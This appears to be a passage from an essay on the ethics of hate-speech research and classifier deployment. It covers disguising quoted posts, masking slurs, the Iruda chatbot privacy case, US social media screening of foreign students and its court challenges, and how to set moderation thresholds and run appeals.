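Verbatim quotation has remained common. In *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 108 health studies, most of them published after 2018. Of the 76 that showed users' posts, 52 quoted them verbatim and 24 paraphrased them. Paraphrasing doesn't guarantee that readers can't find the original post. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of Facebook research in which the original posts could be found within ten minutes for 46% of the studies with verbatim or paraphrased quotations.

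Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested more closely whether disguised quotations can be traced. Reagle took phrases of more than ten words from 22 research reports and searched for the originals with Google, Reddit's search and RedditSearch, which used a third-party archive. Three of the reports quoted users verbatim, and Reagle found 38 of their 41 phrases. In the other 19, the researchers said they had reworded the posts, but Reagle found the originals of about 40% of the reworded phrases, including at least one in 11 of those reports.

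Users had since deleted some of the posts that Reagle found, but copies remained in the archive. Such archives still exist, and Gunturi and colleagues used one to collect Reddit conversations up to May 2026. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* suggests checking before publication that every quoted post is still online, and dropping any that isn't. This check can't account for posts that users delete after the paper appears.

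In 2022, Reagle and Gaur wrote in *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* that they knew of no case in which a failed disguise had harmed anyone. This is weak reassurance, because someone whose manager found their post through a paper might never learn how the manager found it.

### Alternatives to quoting a testimony

Take the testimony about the landlord again:

> The landlord in Mill Street hung up when he heard my accent. Third time since I started at the hospital. This is discrimination.

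A researcher in a hurry might paraphrase it like this:

> The landlord on Mill Street put the phone down when he heard my accent. That's the third time since I started at the hospital.

This would probably fail. Reagle found originals after researchers had inserted a single adjective, changed the punctuation or kept an unusual word. It also helped if the report named the forum and the year, or printed the title of the discussion. Some teams had meant to reword every post but missed a few while revising the paper. A more careful paraphrase changes the details as well as the words:

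> A man letting a flat ended the call soon after I started speaking. It has kept happening since I moved here for work.

Researchers can then search for their disguised version of a quotation, as three of the people Reagle interviewed did. One of them searched Google without limiting the results to Reddit. Reagle added that limit and found 12 of the report's 17 phrases. Reagle and Gaur also advise researchers to describe the forum and dates loosely, and to keep a shared list of every quotation and its disguised version.

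Even a thorough test with search engines may no longer be enough. Li used an AI agent to identify scientists' publications from interviews, and some of the clues were descriptions that did not repeat the papers' wording. An agent might likewise trace a paraphrased testimony to its source if it keeps details such as the accent, the hospital and the third refusal.

Paraphrasing also loses evidence. The careful version no longer shows that the author called the experience discrimination, which matters in a study of how people name what happens to them. Software can make this worse. In *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of posts about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the researcher tried rewording quotations with Microsoft's Copilot. One person had written about using ChatGPT to "confess", a word people with OCD use for a compulsion. Copilot changed it to sharing "confessions", which sounds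 like telling secrets, so the researcher reworded the quotations by hand. For *Spinning words as disguise*, Reagle and Gaur tried two older rewriting tools on ten quotations. One tool turned "She has her boundaries for a reason" into "She has her borders for a factor". Google still found the originals of some rewritten sentences.

Cera (2023), in *Digital ethnography*, argues against paraphrasing, drawing on research on QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. Its followers write messages for insiders to decode, and an outsider who rewords one may remove the clue. Cera also considers it unethical for researchers to restate a racist post in their own words. The argument about coded language is strong, because the exact term is often the evidence. The objection to restating racist posts is less decisive, since quoting them verbatim also repeats the racism. Cera suggests describing the post instead,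 which avoids both problems.

A researcher can also write a composite, which combines details from several posts:

> I rang about four flats last month. Two had gone as soon as I gave my name, and one man just hung up.

*Fabrication as Ethical Practice* (Markham, 2012) defends this method for sensitive topics. Two of Markham's colleagues studied young people who blogged about subjects such as suicide and anorexia, and wrote composite blog entries to protect them. A publisher told the researchers to present the data more accurately or withdraw the paper, and they withdrew it. American research-integrity rules count making up data as misconduct. Markham replies that these rules assume data exists independently of the researcher, whereas qualitative researchers always select and shape what they present.

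That reply works only if readers know which examples are composites. One researcher told Reagle about presenting invented quotations to a group of sociologists, who were upset when they learned the quotations weren't real. Markham recommends explaining how the raw material became the finished account. A label beside each composite would also help. *Stigma and Behavior Change Techniques in Substance Use Recovery* explains that its synthetic quotations are based on representative posts and imitate the site's language.

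Markham concedes that composites can hide variation and make people seem neater than they are. Composites also can't show that anyone wrote such a post, or that a classifier labelled real posts sensibly. An invented example is enough to explain what "hateful" means in a paper, but the team should let reviewers check a sample of the real posts in confidence.

If the exact words matter, the researcher can ask the author for permission to quote them. Even with a large dataset, a team can write to the few people it wants to quote. Zhang and colleagues note that the Association of Internet Researchers recommends leaving consent until researchers want to quote someone. The request should include the passage and explain that searching for it could lead to the author's account. People with the most to fear will probably refuse or not answer, so the quotations may come mainly from confident people.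 The author also can't consent for other people in the post, such as a landlord. Researchers could instead quote from interviews, because search engines have no copy of what people say in them.

Consent still matters when a quotation is disguised. In *Acceptability of Using Social Media Content in Mental Health Research*, Morant, Chilman and colleagues (2021) describe the reaction to their study of tweets about mental health crisis teams. They had ethics approval, paraphrased the tweets and left out specific personal circumstances. Some social media users still found the study intrusive and thought the researchers should have asked. The tweets had revealed problems that interviews and focus groups missed, but the team said it would not use a similar approach again without clear guidance.

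Finally, the researcher can leave out the quotation and give a count, such as this invented one:

> Of 200 testimonies about housing, 63 described a landlord who ended a call after hearing the caller's accent.

Ayers and colleagues prefer that papers not quote posts, arguing that quotations added no scientific value to the papers they reviewed, all of which drew conclusions about populations. That goes too far for research on hate, where readers need examples to see whether the label covers sarcasm or quoted insults. But most testimonies are too risky to quote just to make a paper more vivid. *When “anonymous” is not enough*, which draws on a study of reclaimed slurs, rejects the common defence that a pseudonym already protects a post's author, because someone harassed through their pseudonymous account still suffers the harassment.

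### HarmCheck and the people who handle the text

Hateful posts can also hurt people who had nothing to do with writing them. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, offer a framework for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language. It asks three things about any harmful text:

- **What type of harm is it?** Hate speech, misinformation and stereotypes need different precautions. A false claim needs a correction, for example, while a threat does not.
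- **Did the researchers seek it?** A team building a hate-speech dataset will read a lot of hate but can prepare for it. A team building a translation system from web pages may come across hate without warning.
- **Whom does it affect?** The framework covers the people whom the text represents, those who work with it, and those who read or review the paper.

Kirk and colleagues also provide HarmCheck, a checklist that researchers fill in with short statements and publish with their work. A paper about the invented northerners might complete it like this:

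| Heading | What the paper might state |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Northerners and annotators were most at risk. Annotators could stop at any time and had access to counselling. |
| Preview | A warning appears at least a page before the first hateful example. |
| Distance | Grey type separates the examples from the researchers' own words. |
| Disclaim (optional) | A correction follows the false claim that northerners damage buildings. |
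| Respect | The paper masks slurs and removes personal details. |

A team could fill in this table carelessly, and Kirk and colleagues warn against treating it as a box-ticking exercise. They based their advice on typical projects they knew of, and they don't report testing whether it reduces harm. Still, a reviewer can easily notice an empty row and ask about it.

Annotators and researchers face the longest exposure. Kirk and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to harmful text can cause vicarious trauma, meaning trauma from other people's suffering or abuse. Programmers and dataset curators are also at risk, because they read posts to test searches and find out why a classifier failed. A team can reduce exposure by writing and testing its code with harmless dummy text and using methods that need fewer labelled posts. Kirk and colleagues also recommend a briefing before the work starts,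 regular conversations during it, mental health support and a discussion at the end. Masking offensive words would spare annotators some distress, but they may need to see those words to label a post.

Publication can also expose researchers to attack. After one paper on online misogyny, the researchers received abuse, and people published their personal information, complained to their funders and made freedom-of-information requests to waste their time. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to warn their employer before publication, remove private contact details from the web and decline interviews that seem likely to go badly. A junior researcher can't do all this alone, so the employer should have a plan before it encourages anyone to publicise such work.

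### Masking slurs and warning readers

Researchers can replace a slur with asterisks or a placeholder such as "[SLUR]". Readers can often still recognise a word masked with asterisks, so this may show the researchers' disapproval without sparing readers much. A placeholder hides the word but keeps the sentence's structure. Kirk and colleagues suggest also replacing the group's name, as in "I hate [IDENTITY]", so that the example does not attack anyone in particular.

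Masking can remove what a paper studies. The spelling of a slur may help distinguish friendly use from abuse, and a study of how people evade filters must show the misspellings. Replacing the group's name also prevents comparisons between groups, as in the HateMirage examples. A reasonable compromise is to use placeholders in the main text and print the exact words only where the argument depends on them, perhaps in an appendix with its own warning.

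Kirk and colleagues want a visible warning at least a page before the first harmful example, so that readers can decide whether to continue. Gunturi and colleagues put a warning above their abstract, but they state only that the content may be upsetting or offensive, and a racial stereotype follows in the introduction. A more specific warning, such as one that named racial slurs or threats, would better help readers decide.

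Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that content warnings may reinforce harm, citing work by the psychologists Bridgland and Takarangi on how warnings affect people's reactions to negative memories. But they think clear signposting probably does more good than harm. That seems right if the purpose is to give readers a choice, which a warning can do even if it doesn't make the text less upsetting. However, a reviewer who has agreed to assess the paper has little choice, and a warning doesn't justify including unnecessary examples.

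### Publishing lists of slurs and coded terms

A list of slurs and coded terms lets other researchers repeat a search and helps moderators recognise unfamiliar insults. Gunturi and colleagues publish their list in full. They also publish the sentences they wrote to find posts with racial stereotypes, ten for each of 66 ideas, such as the claim that a group is lazy. Nobody can trace these sentences to a Reddit user, because the researchers invented them. The sentences are also part of the method, so the study would be hard to repeat without them.

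The same list could help people evade detection by showing them which words to avoid, or give harassers new insults. However, people who use coded terms usually know them already, while their targets and moderators may not. Harassers can also find gaps in a filter by posting variations until one gets through. The benefit of publishing established slurs therefore probably outweighs the risk.

The risk is greater when a list reveals how an active filter works. A platform that published its exact blocklist would save harassers the trial and error of evading it. New coded terms also need more caution, because users may abandon a term once they learn that moderators recognise it. Researchers could publish established terms immediately but share recent ones only with moderators and approved researchers for the first few months. This would delay replication but give platforms time to act on the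 recent terms while people still use them.

### Naming people who post hate

Suppose a politician with two million followers and a private person with 40 both post "Never rent to northerners". Naming the politician helps hold them accountable, since voters have an interest in how a public figure uses that influence. Cera asks permission before using posts from small private groups, but not before using, for example, a celebrity's post on a mainstream platform. *When “anonymous” is not enough* lists focusing on well-known public figures and organisations as one way to avoid exposing ordinary users.

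A researcher should quote a politician's exact words, because the politician could deny having said a paraphrase. The quotation should include the date and enough context to show whether the politician was endorsing the hateful sentence or condemning it.

Naming a source can also send it new readers. *Mapping the spectrum of health denialism on Polish-language websites* therefore omits links and the names of authors and websites, and keeps quotations short. It gives each source a code and notes where in the source each quotation appears, so that someone could audit the work. This limits publicity, but readers cannot see who is responsible or how much influence they have.

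The worry about publicity matters more for an obscure account than for a famous one, because a research paper could multiply an audience of 40 but adds almost nothing to an audience of two million. Private individuals who attack others should also be held accountable, but by a platform or a court, which can hear their side and correct a mistake. A name is hard to remove from a published paper. Researchers should therefore name people who use a public position to spread hate, if the name matters to the finding, and leave private individuals unnamed.

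## Uses beyond moderation and conditions for deployment

A classifier from a research paper can end up hiding posts on a platform, choosing what a chatbot learns from, or picking out people for an immigration officer to investigate. These are secondary uses, meaning uses other than the makers' original purpose. The classifier may make the same mistakes in every case, but the harm depends on what happens after it flags a post:

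| Use | What happens when the flag is wrong | Does the author find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a post lower | Fewer people see a harmless post | Rarely |
| Removing a post | The author loses the post, and perhaps the account | Usually, if the platform sends a notice |
| Filtering a model's training data | The model learns less from posts of that kind | No |
| Measuring a platform | The platform appears to host more hate than it does | No |
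| Investigating a person | An official reads the person's posts and may act against them | Perhaps only when the official acts |

A researcher who estimates how many posts on a platform are hateful can tolerate many wrong labels, because the correction described earlier adjusts the total. The correction doesn't identify which posts are hateful, so it doesn't help an official who has to decide about one person. A developer who filters training data can tolerate losing harmless posts at random, since millions remain. But if the filter discards most posts in one dialect, the model will learn less about how speakers of that dialect write.

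Permission for one use does not extend to others. An ethics board that approved a study that counts hateful posts did not consider whether a government should use the resulting classifier to deport people. Similarly, people who give their messages to one service haven't agreed to every later use of them. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company Scatter Lab for training a chatbot on messages that users had submitted to its other apps.

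### The Iruda chatbot

Iruda was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users within a month, and then users complained about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, its developer, ScatterLab, had used about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 people, collected through two of its other apps. The company had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had written in private.

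The two apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but South Korea's privacy regulator decided that users could not have foreseen a chatbot from this phrase and so had not consented. It fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $92,900, or 15 cents for each person whose messages the company used) for eight breaches of privacy law. One breach concerned models that ScatterLab had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with 1,431 messages that still contained 22 names and 34 locations.

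The fine was for misusing personal information. A company with proper consent could presumably have trained an equally offensive chatbot without breaking that law.

In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered ScatterLab to pay the people who had sued it up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* reports that the court rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was scientific research. ScatterLab appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

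### From judging posts to judging people

Investigating a person usually means running a classifier over everything they have posted, which gives it many chances to be wrong. Take a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1%, far below the rates of the commercial services described earlier, and a person with 500 harmless posts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

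1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

Now suppose an agency screens 500 posts from each of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have posted hate, and treats anyone with a flagged post as a suspect. Even if it catches all 100, it will also suspect about 3,900 of the other 9,900, so only 2.5% of its suspects will have posted hate.

If a classifier's errors are independent, requiring more flags protects most harmless people, since about 9% of them would have two or more false flags and 1.4% would have three or more. But the errors are rarely independent, because people keep writing in the same dialect and about the same subjects. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the posts by one person in 20, perhaps because they often quote insults to condemn them, and never wrongly flags anyone else. The average false positive rate is still 0.1%. The share of harmless people with at least one false flag falls from 39% to 5%,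 but those 5% have ten false flags each on average. Nearly all of them have three or more, so a rule that requires several flags would still treat them as persistent offenders.

A correct flag can still mislead an investigator. The post may be ten years old, or the agency may have matched the account to the wrong person.

### Social media screening by the US government

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders that led to social media screening of foreigners in the United States. One made it policy to protect citizens from foreigners who "espouse hateful ideology", and the other concerned antisemitism, especially at universities. In April, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) announced that it would search immigrants' social media for antisemitic activity (Garsd, 2025, *U.S. says it is now monitoring immigrants' social media for antisemitism*). The policy covered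 applicants for permanent residence and foreigners affiliated with educational institutions. According to Newsday, the agency said it would count such activity as a "negative factor" in its decisions.

The government presents this as a matter of security. Secretary of State Marco Rubio relies on a law that allows deportation if a foreigner's presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. US law also permits deportation for endorsing terrorist activity. A defender of the policy could add that someone who publicly praises attacks on Jews may be a danger to Jewish students, and that an officer would be foolish to ignore a public post.

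The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and a scholarly association sued, and a nine-day trial in 2025 revealed how officials had applied the policy to pro-Palestinian students and academics. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account of the court's findings and says the government does not explicitly contest those findings on appeal. The Department of Homeland Security drew more than 5,000 names from the website of Canary Mission, which lists people it considers anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. A special team wrote reports on about 200 people, often repeating unverified accusations. Officials then used the reports to recommend cases to the State Department.

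John Armstrong, the senior official who assessed cases there, had received no formal training or guidance on what counted as antisemitism. He treated opposition to Israel as antisemitic in itself, and considered calling Israel an "apartheid state" a possible ground for deportation. One of his cases was Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written an article criticising her university's response to student resolutions about divestment and protesters. He revoked her visa even though, according to the memo recommending the revocation, Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for terrorism.

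Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the Constitution by targeting people solely for supporting Palestinians and criticising Israel, according to the Associated Press' *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025). He set the policy aside in January 2026. The government has appealed. The Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists the appeal as awaiting a date for oral argument.

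A second federal judge, Noël Wise, ruled against the government in August 2026 in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a case brought by a student newspaper and an anonymous foreign student. The Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026) reports that Wise found the enforcement scheme discriminated against particular viewpoints and was unconstitutionally vague. Hate-speech labels have a similar problem, since their meanings vary between datasets.

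If these rulings stand, a more accurate classifier would not make the policy constitutional, because even a model that detected criticism of Israel perfectly would be identifying people by their protected speech.

### What is known about AI in the screening

The process described in AAUP's brief involved people at every stage. The main source for the use of AI is another lawsuit, brought by three labour unions, including the United Automobile Workers (UAW), which represents many university employees. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. It cites press reports and a government purchasing document that describes software able to find patterns manual searches could not.

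No court has decided whether these allegations are true. On 1 October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the unions were entitled to sue, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The decision did not establish which models the agencies use, how accurate they are, or whether any has led to a revocation.

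AI would matter mostly because of its scale. The special team produced about 200 reports from a list of more than 5,000 names, whereas software could examine every foreign student. The complaint cites an estimate of 1.5 million such students. If each had 500 harmless posts, the classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag at least one post from about 590,000 of them.

A government can also use the same system to target other opinions. The complaint says that the State Department revoked six people's visas in October 2025 over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and that instructions from March 2026 give USCIS officers examples of posts to count heavily against applicants for permanent residence, including one that reads "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". An agency using a language model that follows written rules could add a new category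 by typing a sentence.

The unions say that foreigners are deleting posts and leaving protests and union activities to avoid attention. Anyone who expects an official to read their account has a reason not to post about a racist landlord, whether or not the classifier would flag the post.

### Using hateful data to produce hate

ArabDiscrim warns that someone could train a text generator to imitate the examples labeled "hateful" in a dataset. They could also use a classifier to find which generated posts a filter is likely to miss.

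It is uncertain how much any one dataset would help someone generate insults. People can already download models that write fluent insults in English, so another English dataset would probably help them little. A dataset could help them more if it is in a dialect that models handle badly or contains new coded terms, but moderators also need those datasets most. As with lists of new coded terms, restricted sharing would keep most of the benefit to moderators.

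Models can also produce hate by accident. ScatterLab presumably didn't want its chatbot Iruda to insult users. To prevent this, developers use classifiers to remove hate from training data. This is a good secondary use, provided they check whose harmless posts the filter removes.

### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers give a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a platform acts. Let p be the calibrated probability that a post is hateful. "Calibrated" means that 75% of the posts with a probability of 0.75 really are hateful. Let c_FP be the cost of acting against a harmless post and c_FN the cost of missing a hateful one. The expected costs are:

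Acting: (1 − p) × c_FP

Not acting: p × c_FN

Acting is better when it has the lower expected cost, which happens when:

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. Other actions need other thresholds. These ratios are only illustrations:

| Action | How bad a wrongful action is, compared with a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
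| Rank the post lower | Half as bad | 0.33 |
| Remove the post | 3 times as bad | 0.75 |
| Suspend the account | 9 times as bad | 0.90 |
| Open an investigation | 99 times as bad | 0.99 |

For an investigation, p should be the probability that the person has done something that justifies investigating them. A classifier of single posts cannot provide that probability.

Measuring how much hateful content a platform has doesn't require a threshold. If 1,000 posts each have a calibrated probability of 0.1 of being hateful, about 100 of them are hateful, but counting only posts above 0.75 would give zero.

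The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate on the platform's own posts. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a dataset in which half the posts are hateful, but only 0.7% of the platform's posts are. If hateful posts look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones, a post on the platform that scores 0.75 has about a 2% chance of being hateful. Removing every post that scores above 0.75 would seem cautious but would remove many harmless posts.

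A platform can also pay a person to check the post. Suppose a miss costs 1, a wrongful removal costs 3, a check costs 0.3, and the checker is always right. A check is then the cheapest choice when the probability is between 0.3 and 0.9. The platform should leave the post up below that range and remove it automatically above it. The range shrinks if checks cost more or the checker makes mistakes.

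### Who decides what a mistake costs

Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other, even if nobody has discussed it. A platform that removes posts with a calibrated score above 0.5 treats wrongful removals and misses as equally bad. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, it treats a wrongful removal as nine times worse than a miss.

The platform usually chooses the threshold, but authors and targeted groups suffer most of the harm. The platform has its own concerns, such as advertisers and moderators' wages. It should publish and explain the ratio it uses so that the people affected can object.

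Leaving the choice to whoever runs the classifier seems wrong when the consequences are severe. Öztürk could lose her place at an American university, while the officials who acted on her article bore little of that harm. Legislators and courts should decide how much evidence officials need and which opinions they may not penalise at any level of certainty.

### Human review

*HateDay* concluded that public classifiers make too many errors to remove posts without human review. But human review helps only if the reviewer looks at the evidence and is free to disagree with the classifier.

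The American deportation cases went through several stages of review, which appear to have corrected little. According to AAUP, the Homeland Security official who approved referrals signed every one he received through the new process. The referral letters relied only on the special team's reports, so unchecked accusations in the reports appeared as facts in the letters. When the State Department's memo noted that evidence was missing, a higher official could ignore it.

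A platform can test whether its reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 flagged posts were harmless, so a careful reviewer should reject about 60 flags. One who rejects only two is probably just agreeing with the classifier. The platform can also mix in posts with known answers, including testimonies and counter-speech, and measure the reviewers' errors for each kind. Reviewers need to know the language, see the conversation around each post, and have enough time to read it.

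### Notice and appeal in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or to leave one up, first with the platform and then with an independent body. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms had reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested directly with them. These decisions covered all kinds of content, and people are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong.

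More detail about hate speech comes from one of the independent bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook and TikTok. Its staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026 and gives these results for the hate-speech disputes in which the staff could see the content:

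| What the platform had done | Decisions reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up a post that someone had reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |
| Removed a post as hate speech | 77 | 35 (45%) |

GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content* turned the first result into a much broader claim. The 70% describes disputes that people chose to bring, many of them from organisations that campaign against hate. If a platform judged 100,000 reported posts and got 98% right, the centre would still overturn about 70% of the disputed decisions if people disputed 1,000 of the platform's 2,000 mistakes and 430 of its correct decisions. The table also can't show whether platforms miss more hate than they wrongly remove, because far more people brought disputes about posts left up than about posts taken down.

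The appeals revealed mistakes in both directions. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The centre found that the post in question did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok later reported that it had carried out the recommendation.

In 72% of the centre's more than 10,200 decisions on all subjects, the platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default without anyone reviewing it. The centre's decisions aren't binding, so winning may change nothing. The centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Decisions also took 65 days on average. By then, most people who were going to see a hateful post will have seen it, and a removed warning about a landlord may be restored too late to help the next tenant.

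Appeals therefore work better for finding mistakes than for undoing them. A platform could check which languages and groups its reversed decisions involve and retrain the classifier. To make appeals a reliable remedy, the EU would need to require platforms to hand over the content and act on decisions by a deadline.

### Testing on local data and involving targeted groups

Before using a classifier in a new place, a platform should test it on a random sample of posts from that place, labelled by people who speak the language. Otherwise, the classifier may miss hate speech in that language. Appeals Centre Europe reports that it overturned 84% of the decisions it could review in disputes from the Slovak organisation digiQ over posts attacking Roma, Muslims, Jews and others. Most of the posts were Slovak hate speech that had got past automated filters or that the platforms had never assessed.

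Local tests have to be large if the classifier will be used to judge people. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if a test of n posts finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. A team would therefore need to test 3,000 harmless posts without a false flag to support a claim that the false positive rate is no higher than 0.1%, and would need 3,000 testimonies to claim the same rate for testimonies. A test of 200 posts without a false flag can't rule out a rate of 1.5%, at which someone with 500 harmless posts would almost certainly be falsely flagged at least once.

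Targeted groups can help a platform find failures that its own tests miss, as digiQ did. There is less evidence that involving them changes what platforms do. The three organisations won about two-thirds of their reviewed disputes, but most of the posts stayed online. Consultation is more useful if the group can delay a launch, or if the platform has promised to publish its reply to each objection.

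No organisation speaks for a whole group, and members may disagree about what the label should cover. According to UAW, the second executive order relies on a definition of antisemitism whose lead drafter has criticised its use against political speech. Because even people who helped write a definition may object to how others use it, a platform or an agency should ask about its use as well as its wording.

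### Licences and withdrawal

Honest users can learn from a research-only licence which uses the creators will accept. ArabDiscrim excludes commercial use, and ISAAC's agreement forbids surveillance. A university can enforce such terms against a company that advertises a product trained on its data. But it has no easy way to discover secret use, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have accepted the terms. Even if the creators suspected a classifier, they would have to show that it was trained on their data. Membership inference might provide some evidence, but probably not proof.

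A ban on commercial use can also block good uses. A commercial platform that wants to protect Arabic speakers could not use ArabDiscrim, while a secretive user could ignore the ban. A better licence would allow moderation under stated conditions, such as local testing and a right of appeal, and prohibit using the data to investigate individuals. Enforcing it would still depend on discovering breaches. In the Iruda case, a regulator could demand answers and impose a fine under privacy law. Most university teams could not do as much with a contract.

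If a model runs only on its owner's server, the owner can withdraw it by switching it off, though users then need a replacement, as Perspective's users will when it closes. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the owner can only ask them to delete their copies. ScatterLab's models were on GitHub for 15 months, long enough for anyone interested to save them.

The model's owner should decide before launch what would trigger its withdrawal, such as a false positive rate for one group that is twice the average, because people who come to depend on the model will have reasons to keep it running. The owner should also say what will replace it, since switching off a biased classifier could leave the same group with no protection from abuse.

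### The cost of not deploying

Refusing to deploy a flawed classifier also harms people. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many comparing Black players to monkeys. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 disputes over these comments and found that Meta should have removed the comment in every case, but several were still online. GCN also reports that GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ organisation, found that five of the six platforms it studied had become more hostile to LGBTQ+ users.

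Without a classifier, a platform depends mostly on people reporting posts, so the players and their supporters have to read the abuse to get it removed. Small groups may not have enough members to report everything. Someone who opposes deployment because classifiers harm minorities should count this harm too.

Whether deployment is better than doing nothing depends on what the platform does with the flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 50 were hateful, and the classifier caught 40 of them and wrongly flagged 60 harmless posts. With the same costs as before (1 for a miss, 3 for a wrongful removal and 0.3 for a check), the totals are:

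| What the platform does | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 misses × 1 | 50 |
| Removes every flagged post | 10 misses × 1 + 60 wrongful removals × 3 | 190 |
| Has a person check every flagged post | 10 misses × 1 + 100 checks × 0.3 | 40 |

Removing posts automatically is far worse than doing nothing here, but the classifier is worth using if people review its flags. This result would change with a stricter threshold or with reviewers who approve every flag. It also depends on how the harm of a wrongful removal is weighed against the harm of a miss, because someone who thinks a miss is worse would accept more automatic removal.

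A platform that can't afford enough reviewers could let users apply the classifier to their own feeds and choose their own thresholds. A player who receives racist abuse after every match could hide anything with a score above 0.2, and a harmless post hidden by mistake would lose one reader instead of its whole audience. Hiding posts this way doesn't stop others from reading hateful ones and acting on them, so threats and calls for violence still need a moderator.
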